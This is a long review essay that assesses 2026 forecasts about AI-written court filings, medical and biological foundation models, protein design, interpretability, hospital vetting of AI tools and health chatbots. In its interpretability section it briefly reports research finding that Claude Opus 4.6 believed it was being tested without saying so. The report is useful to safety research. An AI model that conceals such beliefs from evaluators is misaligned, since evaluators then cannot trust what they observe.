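On November 19, researchers from HAI and Stanford's RegLab published the first attempt to measure AI-written filings in state trial courts, which handle nearly all US cases. They examined complaints, the documents that start a lawsuit, from four courts. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports that almost none of the complaints showed signs of AI in 2022, but more than a third of those examined from Santa Clara County did in 2026.

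The increase was much larger among people without lawyers. In Santa Clara, the share of their complaints with signs of AI rose from 19% in 2024 to 72% in 2026, according to Focal News' *Stanford Study Finds AI Use in Bay Area Civil Lawsuits Surged* (2026). Among complaints filed by lawyers, the share was about a third. KQED's *AI Is Drafting More Bay Area Lawsuits, Especially for People Without Lawyers* (2026) reports that the overall figure of more than a third also holds for San Francisco and excludes debt collection cases.

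Software that detects AI-written text works badly on legal documents, because lawyers use a narrow vocabulary and repeat standard phrases. One detector flagged from 10% to 98% of the same Santa Clara complaints, depending on its settings. The researchers therefore started with nearly 1,000 filings that AI had definitely helped to write, because judges had found fake citations in them. They estimated how many new complaints looked more like these filings than like complaints from before ChatGPT.

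As a simplified example of such a correction, suppose a detector flags 80% of filings known to involve AI and 5% of those written before ChatGPT. If it flags 30% of new filings, the estimated share with AI is (30 − 5)/(80 − 5), or 33%. The estimate depends on the known AI filings being typical, but filings with fake citations come from careless users, so the method may miss people who edited the AI's text thoroughly. The researchers consider their estimates conservative.

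Federal courts show a similar trend at a lower level. MLex's *AI Drives Spike In Pro Se Filings But Not Courtroom Success* reports that a study by Shah and Levy flagged AI-generated text in 0.1% of sampled filings from 2019 to 2022, 10.5% in 2025 and 18% in early 2026. More people are suing without a lawyer. *Pro Se Automation*, which covers about 4.6 million federal civil cases, found that their share rose from a steady level of about 11% to 16.8% in the 2025 fiscal year. The timing is consistent with AI contributing to the rise, but it doesn't prove that these people would otherwise have stayed out of court. Georgetown Law's *A Response to Access to Justice in the Age of AI* warns that detectors wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers more often, and many people without lawyers are non-native speakers.

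AI does not seem to have helped these people win. *The New Pro Se* (2026) found that courts were more likely to dismiss federal complaints flagged as AI-written, and that those cases ended at earlier stages. This doesn't show that AI made the complaints worse, because it may have helped people file weak cases they would once have given up on. Ho thinks AI could improve complaints by people with little access to legal knowledge. A professional-looking complaint can still have no legal basis, which neither an AI detector nor a test of writing quality would reveal.

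### Nyarko's forecasts

Standard tests did not become a basic requirement for legal AI in 2026. Tests have improved, and some penalise invented material severely, but there is no sign that courts or most law firms insist on them. Ho's remark in July about how little anyone knows also counts against the forecast, especially since Ho is one of Nyarko's co-authors.

The forecast that AI would take on harder legal work came true in part. Testers now give AI agents whole legal assignments instead of single questions, and vendors such as Harvey want to be judged on them. But results on long documents are still uneven, and tests don't measure how often firms trust AI with such work. Nyarko's suggestion that GDPval "could" steer development was too cautious to earn much credit. Artificial Analysis now uses GDPval to rank models from many companies, which gives developers a reason to care about it,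 though even OpenAI left it out of GPT-6 Astra's results.

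## Foundation models for medicine and biology

Medical AI was slow to build because experts had to label the training data. Langlotz told Lynch that newer training methods had dramatically cut the cost of this labeling. He expected a "ChatGPT moment" for medicine soon, once developers trained models on health datasets about as large as the text datasets used to train chatbots.

Shah expected more models that could forecast diagnoses, responses to treatment or the course of a disease without labels made for each task. Altman thought scientists might learn how best to combine different types of biological data, and expected them to study more closely how their models reach an answer.

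### Learning without labels

Suppose a hospital wants software that detects diabetic eye disease in retinal photographs. In the older approach, eye doctors label 50,000 photographs as healthy or diseased. At a minute each, that takes more than 800 hours of their time, and the model can recognise only that disease.

In self-supervised learning, the training software hides most of each photograph and the model has to fill in the gaps. The original photograph supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label it. To fill in a blood vessel that runs through a hidden patch, the model has to learn what vessels usually look like. Developers then need far fewer labelled photographs, perhaps a thousand, to adapt the model to a particular disease. Yukun Zhou and colleagues used this approach in 2023 to build RETFound, a model trained on 1.6 million retinal images.

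Doctors still have to label the photographs that developers use to test the model. A model can also learn things nobody wanted it to, such as how two brands of camera differ, because knowing this helps it fill in gaps too.

Langlotz said patient privacy had made medicine slower than the chatbot companies to collect huge datasets. Self-supervised learning on smaller datasets had already shown promise in fields such as radiology, pathology and cardiology.

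### Forecasting a patient's next diagnosis

A medical record is a sequence of events, so a model can learn from it much as an LLM learns from text:

1. Developers turn each record into a list of codes with dates or ages, such as "high blood pressure, 48" and "type 2 diabetes, 53".
2. The model learns to predict the next event from the earlier ones, and usually when it will happen.
3. Given a new patient's history, the model generates many possible futures, one event at a time.
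4. The share of those futures that contain a diagnosis is the patient's estimated risk.

If 12 of 100 simulated futures include heart failure within five years, the estimated risk is 12%. With so few simulations, chance alone gives this estimate a margin of error of about 6 percentage points either way. The later part of each patient's record shows whether heart failure occurred, so doctors don't have to label the records.

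Delphi-2M, which Artem Shmatko and colleagues published in *Nature* in September 2025, gives every possible event a yearly rate. The chance that event i comes next is its share of the total:

P(i comes next) = r_i / (r_1 + r_2 + … + r_n)

Here r_i is the rate of event i and n is the number of possible events. Suppose a patient's yearly rates are 0.02 for diabetes, 0.01 for a heart attack and 0.07 for everything else. The total is 0.10, so the average wait for the next event is ten years, and there is a 20% chance that it will be diabetes. After each new event, the model recalculates all the rates.

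CoMET, a model from the medical software company Epic and its research partners, appeared in August 2025 and was trained on records that hospitals keep in Epic's software. SleepFM, which Rahul Thapa and colleagues at Stanford and elsewhere published in January 2026, was trained on overnight recordings made in sleep clinics.

| Model | Training data | Main result |
|---|---|---|
| Delphi-2M | About 400,000 volunteers in the UK Biobank study | Forecasts over 1,000 diseases about as well as models built for a single disease |
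| CoMET | 118 million patients, 115 billion medical events | Matched or beat specially trained models on most of 78 tasks |
| SleepFM | About 65,000 people, 585,000 hours of sleep | Predicted 130 conditions from one night's recording with a C-index of at least 0.75 |

The C-index is the chance that, of two people, the model predicts a higher risk for the one who falls ill first. A similar measure, the AUC, is the chance that the model ranks someone who develops a disease above someone who doesn't. Guessing scores 0.5 on both measures, and a perfect model scores 1.

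Delphi-2M had the toughest test on people outside the population it was trained on. Researchers ran it on 1.9 million Danes without changing its parameters, and its average AUC was about 0.67, compared with about 0.76 on British volunteers from UK Biobank whom it had not seen in training. The two tests were set up differently, so the change of country explains only part of the drop. UK Biobank's volunteers are also healthier than the average Briton, and the model learned some patterns that came from how the study collected its records.

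CoMET's tests used data from the same national database as its training, so they are weaker evidence of how it would perform at hospitals with other software. SleepFM did well on data from a study of sleep and heart disease that was not used in its pretraining. But it needed labelled outcomes to forecast disease from the general patterns it had learned in sleep data, so it isn't quite what Shah described.

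In 2024 a team that included Shah tested a model trained on the records of 2.57 million Stanford patients at a children's hospital in Toronto and on records from a Boston hospital. After some adaptation with local data, it matched conventional models trained on all of the local records. A hospital could therefore save a lot of work by starting with a model trained elsewhere, but it would still need its own data and staff.

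A model with a good AUC can still be a disappointing tool. Suppose 1 in 1,000 people develop a disease each year, and a model with an AUC of roughly 0.88 catches half of those cases by flagging 5% of the population. Among 100,000 people, it flags about 5,000, of whom 50 develop the disease that year and 99% don't. That might be acceptable if the next step is a cheap blood test, but not if it is a biopsy.

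Shah's forecast partly came true. Some models predict illness reasonably well without task-specific labels, but Delphi-2M and CoMET came out before he made the forecast, and SleepFM still needed labels.

### One model or several

A patient's data may include DNA, scans, blood tests and doctors' notes. Developers can train one large model on all of these together ("early fusion"), or train a separate model for each type and combine the models afterwards ("late fusion").

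Altman explained the difference to Lynch using a model that combines DNA, RNA (the working copies that cells make of their genes) and proteins. If the DNA data turns out to be bad, developers can rebuild only the DNA part of a late-fusion model, but they have to rebuild all of an early-fusion model. For example, if training costs $5 million for the DNA part, $2 million for the RNA part, $3 million for the protein part and $0.5 million for the part that joins them, rebuilding the DNA and joining parts would cost $5.5 million. Retraining a single model of the same total size would cost about $10 million.

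Developers who rebuild a DNA model can't safely leave the joining part unchanged. The rebuilt model may represent the same gene with completely different numbers, which the joining part would process incorrectly.

Late fusion also makes better use of incomplete data. In a group of 100,000 patients, 60% might have had a scan and 10% might have had their DNA sequenced. If the two are unrelated, only 6,000 patients would have both. Separate models can learn from all 60,000 scans and all 10,000 genomes. A single model can also learn from patients with gaps in their data, but only if it is designed to.

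The case for early fusion is that some facts matter only in combination. A gene variant and a high level of a protein might each be harmless alone but dangerous together. If the DNA model and the protein model each pass on only a risk score, both scores will be low, and the part that combines them won't be able to detect the danger. Fuller summaries reduce the problem but may still leave out the detail that matters.

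Among recent models, SleepFM falls somewhere between the two approaches. It has separate parts for brain, heart, muscle and breathing signals, but its training made each part's summary of a stretch of sleep resemble the average of the others' summaries. The Institute for Protein Design and NVIDIA's *RFD4-Proteina*, a new model for designing biological molecules, is closer to early fusion because it puts molecules' chemistry and shapes into one shared internal space.

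Evo 2, which the Arc Institute and its partners released in February 2025, partly avoids the choice. It was trained only on DNA, but it can also predict some effects of mutations on RNA and proteins, because DNA carries the instructions for both. The same approach wouldn't work for scans or doctors' notes, because DNA doesn't contain that information.

Nobody has settled the question with these models, because each was built for a different job. A fair test would train both designs on the same data with the same computing budget, then compare their accuracy, ease of updating and tolerance of bad data. The clarity Altman hoped for, and said "may" come in 2026, did not arrive.

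### Looking inside the models

Altman told Lynch that an accurate prediction isn't enough in science, because researchers also need to know how the model reached it. One way to find out is to study attention, the part of many models that sets how strongly each piece of the input influences the others. Altman had just published a paper on attention in protein models. He also mentioned a second method, sparse autoencoders.

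When a model processes a protein, each layer produces a long list of numbers, known as activations. A single number often seems to respond to several unrelated things, so reading the list directly may not help much. A **sparse autoencoder** is a second, smaller network that tries to rewrite the list as a mixture of a few "features", each with one meaning. It has an encoder and a decoder:

f = max(0, W_e x + b_e)

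x̂ = W_d f + b_d

- x is the list of activations, say 1,000 numbers.
- f is the list of feature strengths, which is usually much longer, say 10,000 numbers. The "max" turns negative values into zero.
- x̂ is the decoder's attempt to rebuild x from the features.
- W_e, W_d, b_e and b_d are numbers that the autoencoder learns.

Training reduces a loss with two terms:

L = Σ(x − x̂)² + λ Σf

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second penalizes the total strength of the features, which pushes most of them to zero. The researcher chooses λ, the weight of that penalty.

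Suppose one solution has an error of 4 and a total feature strength of 20, and a sparser one has an error of 5 and a total strength of 12. With λ = 0.1 the losses are 6.0 and 6.2, so training selects the first solution. With λ = 0.2 they are 8.0 and 7.4, so it selects the second. The features a researcher finds therefore depend partly on the researcher's choice of λ.

Elana Simon and James Zou at Stanford applied the method to ESM-2, a language model for proteins. They found up to 2,548 features per layer that matched known biological concepts, such as binding sites, compared with at most 46 individual neurons per layer. One feature responded to the Nudix box, a short pattern found in a family of enzymes. It also responded strongly to a protein whose entry in a standard database didn't mention the pattern, and a second database confirmed that the protein has it. The feature revealed a gap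 in one database rather than new biology, but the example shows how features can point researchers to something they had missed.

An example from January 2026 came closer to a discovery. The interpretability company Goodfire and the biotechnology company Prima Mente examined a model that detects Alzheimer's disease from fragments of DNA in the blood. They found that the model relied heavily on the fragments' lengths, which suggested a new kind of marker for the disease.

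#### Weaknesses of sparse autoencoders

The autoencoder never rebuilds the activations exactly, so its features leave out some of what the model does. A larger autoencoder may split one feature into several, so it is hard to say which set of features is right. A feature that is active on binding sites may accompany the model's answer without contributing to it. Researchers can check this by changing the feature's strength and seeing whether the answer changes.

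The method has also done poorly in some practical comparisons. In March 2025 Google DeepMind's interpretability team reported that sparse autoencoders were worse than a much simpler technique at detecting harmful requests to a chatbot. By December the team had turned from "ambitious reverse-engineering" to more practical problems, according to Smith's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*.

Cammarata raises a more basic objection in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Researchers usually train sparse autoencoders because of superposition, the idea that a network with too few neurons packs unrelated concepts into the same ones. Cammarata, who works at Goodfire and helped find the original evidence for superposition, now thinks researchers misread that evidence. From early checks of the language model Qwen3-32B, he estimates that about 90% of the neuron directions had one main job and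 only 2% to 4% were not yet understood. If that is right, scientists could study the neurons directly.

Simon and Zou's result seems to contradict this, since so few neurons in ESM-2 matched a known concept. Cammarata might reply that their tools were too weak, which is how he explains similar failures with language models. But his essay is informal and deals with models of images and text, so it gives little reason to assume that a protein model is equally tidy, especially as people can recognise a neuron for the *Titanic* far more easily than one for a protein fold they have never seen.

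Anthropic's interpretability team announced its own change of priorities on December 3. For years it had mainly aimed to understand neural networks fully by breaking them down into interpretable parts. Lindsey (2026) wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that the team now favours research likely to help with AI safety within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models do more of their reasoning without writing it down, so people need other ways to spot bad behaviour.

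*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of the team's newer tools, which turns activations into sentences. One copy of an LLM learns to describe an activation, and another copy learns to rebuild the activation from that description. A better description makes the activation easier to rebuild. The tool helped reveal cases in which Claude Opus 4.6 believed it was being tested but didn't mention it.

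This tool would be hard to use on the models Altman had in mind, because it starts with copies of the model under study, and a model that has learned only amino acids or diagnosis codes can't write English. Biologists may therefore need sparse autoencoders for longer than Anthropic does. Anthropic hasn't dropped them completely, though. Its June *Circuits Updates* (2026) still called them "a valuable tool".

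Altman's forecast of more research into how scientific models work internally came partly true. The Alzheimer's study is a good example from 2026, but no count shows an increase in such research, and two leading AI companies had become less ambitious about the wider goal of understanding how AI models work.

### A general model designs proteins

Proteins are chains of amino acids that fold into a shape, and many drugs work by binding to a particular protein in the body. People who design such binders usually use specialised models. RFdiffusion, for example, starts with a random arrangement and removes the noise step by step until a plausible protein shape appears. Another model then chooses amino acids that should fold into that shape.

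On November 24 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose models could do much of this with reasoning and ordinary computer code. To design a binder for one receptor of the immune system, the model first proposed how the two proteins might fit together. It then wrote and ran code to explore suitable shapes and amino acids. The company Onava made the proteins and tested them, with these results reported by 凤凰网科技's *OpenAI称GPT-6可独立设计蛋白质结构，实验成功率仍落后于专用模型* (2026):

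| Task | Designs tested | Designs that bound |
|---|---|---|
| New small proteins for five targets | 322 | 35 (10.9%) |
| New binding loops for six nanobodies (small antibodies) | 182 | 128 (70%) |
| Redesigned pieces of five antibody drugs | 272 | 179 (66%) |

The last two success rates are much higher largely because the models were changing proteins that already bound. The first task is harder. Of its 35 successes, 18 were for one target and only one was for the hardest target, according to oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026).

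RFdiffusion's original paper reported a success rate of 19%. OpenAI's 10.9% is based on 322 designs, which gives it a margin of error of about 3.4 points, so chance doesn't explain the difference. The choice of targets may explain it, because some proteins are much harder to bind than others. Specialised models also supplied the amino acid sequences in the first task and selected the candidates for testing, so several models contributed to the 10.9%. A fair comparison would put shapes from RFdiffusion and GPT-6.2 through the same steps for the same targets.

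OpenAI's models looked stronger in computer-based tests. On MotifBench, which tests the design of proteins around a given fragment, an unreleased OpenAI model succeeded with 43.7% of its designs, against 27.8% for RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 scored slightly below RFdiffusion. GPT-6.2 predicted how small molecules fit into proteins with 93% success, compared with 50% for the specialised model DiffDock-L. oaoage notes that the models may have memorised some of the benchmark answers, and that they were weak at predicting a protein's whole structure from its sequence.

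OpenAI itself has given a good reason for caution about such scores. Its *Accelerating life sciences research with Retro Biosciences*, which describes an earlier model trained specially on proteins, warned that computer tests of protein models are "often of limited value" because better scores may not mean better results in the real world. Binding is also only an early step towards a drug, which has to be safe, stable and effective in the body.

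Still, a general model did work that seemed to need a specialist model, and OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities* found evidence of binding for all five targets. This is some evidence against Langlotz's expectation that the leap in medicine would come from training on huge amounts of health data. If a general model can design a new protein by reasoning from its training text, it may be able to work out a difficult diagnosis the same way. General LLMs have done well in diagnosis trials. DeepRare, a system for diagnosing rare diseases that researchers in Shanghai described in 2025, also relies on LLMs that search the medical literature and use specialised tools.

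The comparison is limited, though, because patient records are private, while biologists have published protein structures and sequences for decades, so a general model has probably seen many of them. A model can't work out from textbooks how often people with certain blood test results develop kidney disease ten years later if nobody has published the answer. Langlotz's premise is therefore weaker for diagnosis, which depends heavily on written knowledge, than for forecasting.

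OpenAI also still builds specialised models. Its *Introducing GPT-Rosalind* describes a reasoning model built for life-science research, with extra knowledge of chemistry and genomics and better use of scientific tools. The model came out of preview in September. The most likely future for biology may be a general model that plans the work and specialised ones that do parts of it, as happened in the first of Onava's tests.

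### Has medicine had its "ChatGPT moment"?

Langlotz compared the coming change to "the magic moment" when people discovered what chatbots could do, but didn't say how to recognise it. A reasonable test is whether a model trained on health data has repeated what made ChatGPT a turning point in late 2022.

| Condition | ChatGPT | Models trained on health data |
|---|---|---|
| One model does many tasks | Yes | Yes, CoMET did well on 78 |
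| Huge training data | About 300 billion tokens for its predecessor GPT-3 | 151 billion tokens for CoMET |
| Works in new places without adaptation | Yes, for anyone with a browser | Partly, since Delphi-2M was less accurate in Denmark |
| Huge numbers of people use it within months | Yes, an estimated 100 million in about two | No sign of this |

The data condition is closer to being met than one might expect. CoMET's training set is half the size of GPT-3's, but about a hundredth of the size of the largest sets now used for chatbots. It could grow, since Epic's database holds records of about 300 million patients, and CoMET's forecasts kept improving as the researchers added data and made the model larger.

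These models clearly fail the condition of public use. That condition is arguably unfair, because a hospital can't release a risk model as casually as a company releases a chatbot. But there is also no sign that they meet a looser condition, that thousands of doctors have started to rely on one such model in their daily work. Many people do ask ChatGPT and its rivals about their health, and that may turn out to be medicine's real ChatGPT moment, but those general chatbots are not the biomedical models Langlotz described.

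The moment he forecast had not arrived by early December 2026, but "soon" has no date, so the forecast cannot be judged yet. His more specific claim, that the new models would make medical AI more accurate and help diagnose rare diseases, partly came true. CoMET beat some specially trained models, but Delphi-2M only matched existing ones, and neither has been shown to diagnose diseases for which there is little data.

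## AI in hospitals and in patients' hands

Altman told Lynch that hospital executives faced "a tsunami of noise" from start-ups. He expected hospitals to start developing ways to judge a product's technical features, the population it was trained on, how much it disrupted staff, its financial return and the quality of the resulting decisions. Shah expected developers frustrated by slow-moving hospitals to release free apps directly to users, faster than researchers could test them.

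### How Stanford's hospitals assess AI

Stanford Health Care, where Shah is chief data scientist, puts every new AI tool through an assessment called FURM, for "fair, useful and reliable AI models". Callahan, McElfresh and colleagues (2024), in *Standing on FURM ground*, describe three stages:

1. Reviewers decide whether the tool is worth having. They map the decisions it would affect, simulate its benefits, project its costs and income, and look for ethical problems.
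2. They work out whether the hospital can run it. This includes the data and computers it needs, staff training, and who will pay for it and take responsibility for it.
3. They plan a "silent" trial, in which the model runs on current patients but staff don't see its output, and then a "loud" trial in which staff act on it. They also plan how to monitor the tool and when to update or retire it.

The simulation accounts for how many patients the staff can help. Suppose a model finds 30 patients a week who need a scan, but the clinic has only 10 free appointments. Another model that finds 36 would score higher on a benchmark but wouldn't help any more patients.

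For the ethics review, a Stanford group called HEAL-AI interviews the people affected. The group focuses on points where developers, clinicians and patients have conflicting values or expectations, according to its *Our Process*.

Callahan and colleagues reported the results for the first six proposals:

| Proposed use | Patients a year | Finances | Approved by 2024? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Better documentation and billing codes | 35,000 | Pays for itself | Yes |
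| Finding calcium in heart arteries on CT scans | 5,800 | Pays for itself | No |
| Detecting sepsis caught in hospital | 2,700 | Needs outside support | No |
| Finding narrowed arteries in the limbs | 1,400 | Pays for itself | Yes |
| Preventing emergency visits by cancer patients | 700 | Needs outside support | No |
| Finding a severe type of heart attack | 150 | Needs outside support | No |

Money was a major reason for the rejections. The heart-attack tool would have helped too few patients for its cost, and the cancer proposal required full-time nurses to contact a fairly small group. For the sepsis model, the projected cost of missed cases was too high compared with the benefit of the cases it detected. Reviewers also warned that the documentation tool could increase patients' bills, but the hospital went ahead with it.

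The assessment takes a lot of staff time. With two assessments in progress, the team could complete about one stage a month, so each stage took about two months. At that rate, a hospital that received 100 proposals would need more than eight years to put them all through the first stage. But the review probably costs little compared with a bad purchase, since Callahan and colleagues cite an estimate of over $200,000 for integrating a single model into a hospital's work.

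By January 2026 Stanford had a broader idea of return on investment. In Healthcare Innovation's *Stanford Health Care Focuses on Fair, Useful, and Reliable AI Models* (2026), Stanford's chief medical information officer, Christopher Sharp, distinguished "hard" value, such as savings or shorter hospital stays, from "soft" value. Stanford uses AI scribes, which write notes from conversations between doctors and patients, to improve doctors' work rather than to increase the number of patients they see. According to Stanford HAI, the scribes typically saved 20 minutes per half day of clinic in a Stanford study of 48 physicians.

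### Hospitals with less money

Other hospitals can use FURM for free, but only the simulation is available as software. The rest requires interviews, financial analysis and the hospital's own staff, who know its systems. Stanford's GUIDE-AI Lab is working to make the framework available to other health systems.

Small hospitals also have fewer patients over whom to spread the cost of a tool. If integration costs $200,000, the first-year cost per patient is about $6 for a tool that affects 35,000 people and about $1,300 for one that affects 150. A small hospital can therefore have good reason to reject a tool that pays for itself at Stanford.

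Paige Nong and colleagues analysed a 2023 survey of US hospitals and found that 65% used predictive models. Of those, 61% had checked the models' accuracy on their own patients and 44% had checked for bias. Hospitals with high profit margins were more likely to test models locally. So less wealthy hospitals have something like Stanford's process, but often only parts of it.

Several small hospitals could share the work by keeping a joint list of approved AI tools, like the lists hospitals keep of approved drugs. Each hospital would still have to check that a tool worked on its own patients. A paper by Abulibdeh and colleagues, summarised by the medical reference service epocrates, recommends that health systems vet tools against local standards and track them afterwards.

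### Free AI for doctors

OpenEvidence, one of Shah's two examples of the direct route, answers doctors' questions using the medical literature. Its monthly users rose from 355 in January 2024 to 703,265 in June 2026, according to a JAMA study described in Harvard Medical School's *First Large-Scale Study Shows How Doctors Use AI in Medicine*. Over that period, about 950,000 US physicians, physician assistants and nurse practitioners sent it 270 million queries.

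The company doesn't charge these users. Instead, drug and device makers pay to advertise to them. Sacra's *OpenEvidence wins physicians bypassing procurement* estimates that this advertising brought in about $150 million a year by late 2025. MedCity News' *Thunderstruck By OpenEvidence’s $12B Valuation?* (2026) put the number of regular users at more than 757,000 early in 2026, so advertisers were paying roughly $200 a year per clinician. That count is higher than the JAMA study's figure for June, probably because "regular" use is a looser standard than monthly use. By October investors valued the company at $15 billion, according to Stenlund's *AI-tjänst för läkare exploderar i USA* (2026).

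A free tool avoids the delay Shah described. Sacra says that selling software to a hospital and getting it into use often takes 18 to 24 months, whereas a doctor can start using OpenEvidence without anyone approving a budget. The original product also didn't need patients' records, but that is changing. Hughes (2026) reported in *OpenEvidence rolls out free EHR integration for US hospitals* that on December 3 the company offered to integrate with every US hospital's electronic records for free. OpenEvidence's home page describes the service as compliant with HIPAA, the US medical privacy law, but hospitals will still need to decide which records it can read.

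The JAMA study did not measure whether the answers were correct or helped patients. According to *OpenEvidence* (2026), a French-language article on the study, about a third of the questions were about treatment and 13.9% about diagnosis, although most published tests of medical AI focus on diagnosis or exam questions. Depending on the specialty, 35% to 88% of questions were outside the doctor's own field, where mistakes are harder to spot. Three of the study's authors work for OpenEvidence.

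Advertising creates another risk. *AI chatbot treatment recommendations are swayed by drug ads* (Shryock, 2026) describes a test of 12 AI models on 33 physician-written cases. A clearly labelled drug advertisement raised the share of answers that chose the advertised drug from 35% to 47.6%. The test doesn't show that OpenEvidence's answers favour its advertisers, because a company can keep advertisements out of the text its model reads. However, outsiders can't easily check whether it does.

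Larger companies followed the same route. OpenAI launched a free version of ChatGPT for physicians in April, according to EMARKETER's *Openevidence Trends & Statistics*. The same source had reported in January that unapproved AI use was growing in hospitals. Stanford can use FURM to keep a tool out of its own systems, but it can't easily stop doctors from using one on their phones.

### Chatbots for patients

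In January 2026 OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a separate part of ChatGPT where people can connect their medical records and data from apps such as Apple Health. OpenAI said that over 230 million people a week already asked ChatGPT about health, though that figure is for ChatGPT as a whole. A few days later, Anthropic announced similar connections for paying US users of Claude. Both companies said they would not train their models on this health data, and OpenAI said it would keep advertisements away from conversations about health.

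These promises matter because HIPAA mainly covers health care providers, insurers and their contractors. When patients copy their records into a consumer chatbot, HIPAA generally does not protect the copy. The company's terms and ordinary consumer law apply instead.

Many people get medical answers from AI without choosing a health product. Stanford HAI found that Google showed an AI-written summary for 84% to 92% of health searches, depending on the type of question.

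Regulation depends largely on what a company says its product is for. In the US, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates software meant to diagnose or treat disease as a medical device. The law exempts some software that advises health professionals, provided they can check the basis for its advice. A literature tool that cites its sources fits this exemption fairly well. The exemption does not cover software for patients. However, OpenAI says ChatGPT Health is not intended for diagnosis or treatment, which helps keep it outside the rules even if people use it for those purposes.

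In January, the FDA relaxed its guidance on software for professionals. Ethical Psychology, a blog on health care ethics, notes that this shifts more responsibility to developers and health systems. However, health systems can't take much responsibility for apps they didn't buy.

Formal approval didn't guarantee good evidence either. The FDA had authorised 1,357 AI devices by December 2025, but according to epocrates' summary of a paper by Abulibdeh and colleagues, only three had been tested for their effect on patient outcomes.

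In the autumn the US health secretary praised second opinions from AI, and a day later the American Medical Association and five specialty societies replied that calling AI smarter than physicians diminishes their expertise (Littrell (2026), in *Six physician groups push back on claims that AI is better informed*). These groups have a professional stake, but there is little evidence so far about how such second opinions affect patients.

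### Microsoft's test on difficult cases

The most impressive result of the year came from Microsoft's MAI-DxO, which uses an "orchestrator" to make a language model act as a panel of doctors. According to Reuters' *Microsoft develops AI tool that can diagnose ‘sequentially’ like a doctor* (2026), the system decides what to ask the patient, orders tests, and updates its hypotheses as the results arrive. Most earlier medical AI received all the information at once.

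The researchers tested it on 304 difficult cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine* and on a set of more typical emergency cases. EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026) gives these results from the study, which appeared in *Science* on October 22:

| Cases | MAI-DxO | Physicians | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Difficult cases, physicians without references | 83% | 22% | 3.8 |
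| Difficult cases, physicians with textbooks and online references | 83% | 36% | 2.3 |
| Emergency cases | 80% | 47% | 1.7 |

Physicians did much better when they could look things up, as they can at work. An earlier version of the study, *Sequential Diagnosis with Language Models* (2025), claimed that AI was four times as accurate as experienced physicians. But those physicians worked without search engines, textbooks or colleagues, as The Stack's *Microsoft says AI in a white jacket beats doctors' diagnoses by far* pointed out.

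The new comparison is fairer but still favours the AI, because the physicians were generalists working alone, while in a real hospital specialists or teams would handle the hardest cases. 박 (2026), in *의사보다 낫네"…MS, 의학 진단 도구 'MAI-DxO' 공개*, relays this objection from the website TechCrunch. Still, a lead of 47 points is too large to dismiss, and many patients see a generalist long before they reach a specialist.

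The simulation could also overstate the benefit in a clinic because journals publish cases with a striking diagnosis, so the difficult set contains hardly anyone whose symptoms turn out to be harmless. The set therefore can't be used to measure how often the system would raise false alarms, which can easily outnumber correct warnings when a disease is rare. The same is true of models that forecast illness. This is less of a problem with the emergency cases, where the AI's lead was smaller.

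Information is also easier to get in a simulation. A program with the case file answers each question clearly, but real patients forget things, misunderstand questions or leave out embarrassing symptoms, and real test results may take days. A correct diagnosis also helps only if the doctor believes it and a useful treatment exists.

Microsoft plans a study at Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston, in which patients will interact with MAI-DxO and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'. The system had no results from live patients when Microsoft AI published its October announcement, *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026).

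### Evidence from real people

In a randomised trial, Andrew Bean and colleagues at the University of Oxford found a very large gap between chatbots' knowledge and their usefulness. The researchers gave 1,298 people in the UK descriptions of medical situations and asked what might be wrong and where to seek help. Some used one of three LLMs, and a control group used whatever they normally would, such as a search engine.

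On their own, the LLMs named a relevant condition in about 95% of cases. People using them did so in less than 35%, and were no better than the control group at choosing where to seek help. Users often left out important details, and the LLMs' replies mixed good suggestions with bad ones. A higher score on medical questions wouldn't by itself have fixed either problem. The models date from 2024, and newer ones may be better at asking follow-up questions. The participants were also acting out scenarios, not worrying about their own health.

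Researchers at Mount Sinai in New York ran the first independent safety test of ChatGPT Health within weeks of its launch. They gave it 60 written cases under 16 conditions, such as changes in the patient's race or sex. In about half of the emergencies, it recommended less urgent care than the patient needed. These cases were simulated too, so they can't show how many users came to harm.

Leading LLMs made 11.8 to 14.6 severely harmful recommendations per 100 cases on the NOHARM benchmark, according to Stanford HAI. About three quarters of the errors were omissions, such as failing to recommend a critical test. A doctor who checks only what the AI wrote can easily miss these. The NOHARM study also found that the best models were safer than generalist physicians, so the error rate alone is no reason to avoid AI.

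Results with real medical records are encouraging. Michigan Public's *In real-world test, an AI model did better than doctors* (2026) describes a study in *Science* that included patients an emergency department had already treated. According to Stanford HAI, OpenAI's o1 gave an exact or very close diagnosis in 67% to 83% of 76 cases, depending on how much information was available, and beat two experienced physicians at every stage. But the model relied on notes by doctors and nurses, who had already examined the patients and decided what to record.

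A few studies followed AI into actual care:

- Penda Health and OpenAI compared clinicians with and without an AI assistant over about 40,000 visits to clinics in Nairobi. Those with the assistant made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors, but patients' own reports of recovery did not differ significantly.
- UC San Diego Health introduced a model that warns of sepsis, and deaths among sepsis patients fell by 17%, or 1.9 percentage points. The study compared periods before and after the change, so other improvements in care could explain part of the fall.
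- In Sweden, a randomised trial of over 100,000 women found that AI-supported breast screening detected 29% more cancers and cut radiologists' reading work by 44%.

The Swedish trial is the strongest of these because it assigned women to AI-supported screening at random. But it tested a specialised tool inside an organised programme, so it is weak evidence about a chatbot that answers any medical question. The Nairobi study is closer to the direct tools, and it shows that clinics with modest budgets can take part in serious testing if a developer helps. OpenAI's involvement is a reason for some caution about the result.

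### Which grew faster, use or testing?

Altman's forecast came true, but it deserves little credit because hospitals had started this work well before 2026. Stanford had published its assessment process in 2024. It now applies the process to every new AI tool, and Stanford Health Care's *Enhancing Patient Care With AI* says other health systems can use it. Altman also wanted such methods to reach hospitals with less money and expertise, which mostly has not happened. Stanford HAI notes that health care providers who buy ready-made AI often have no effective way to monitor its usefulness over time.

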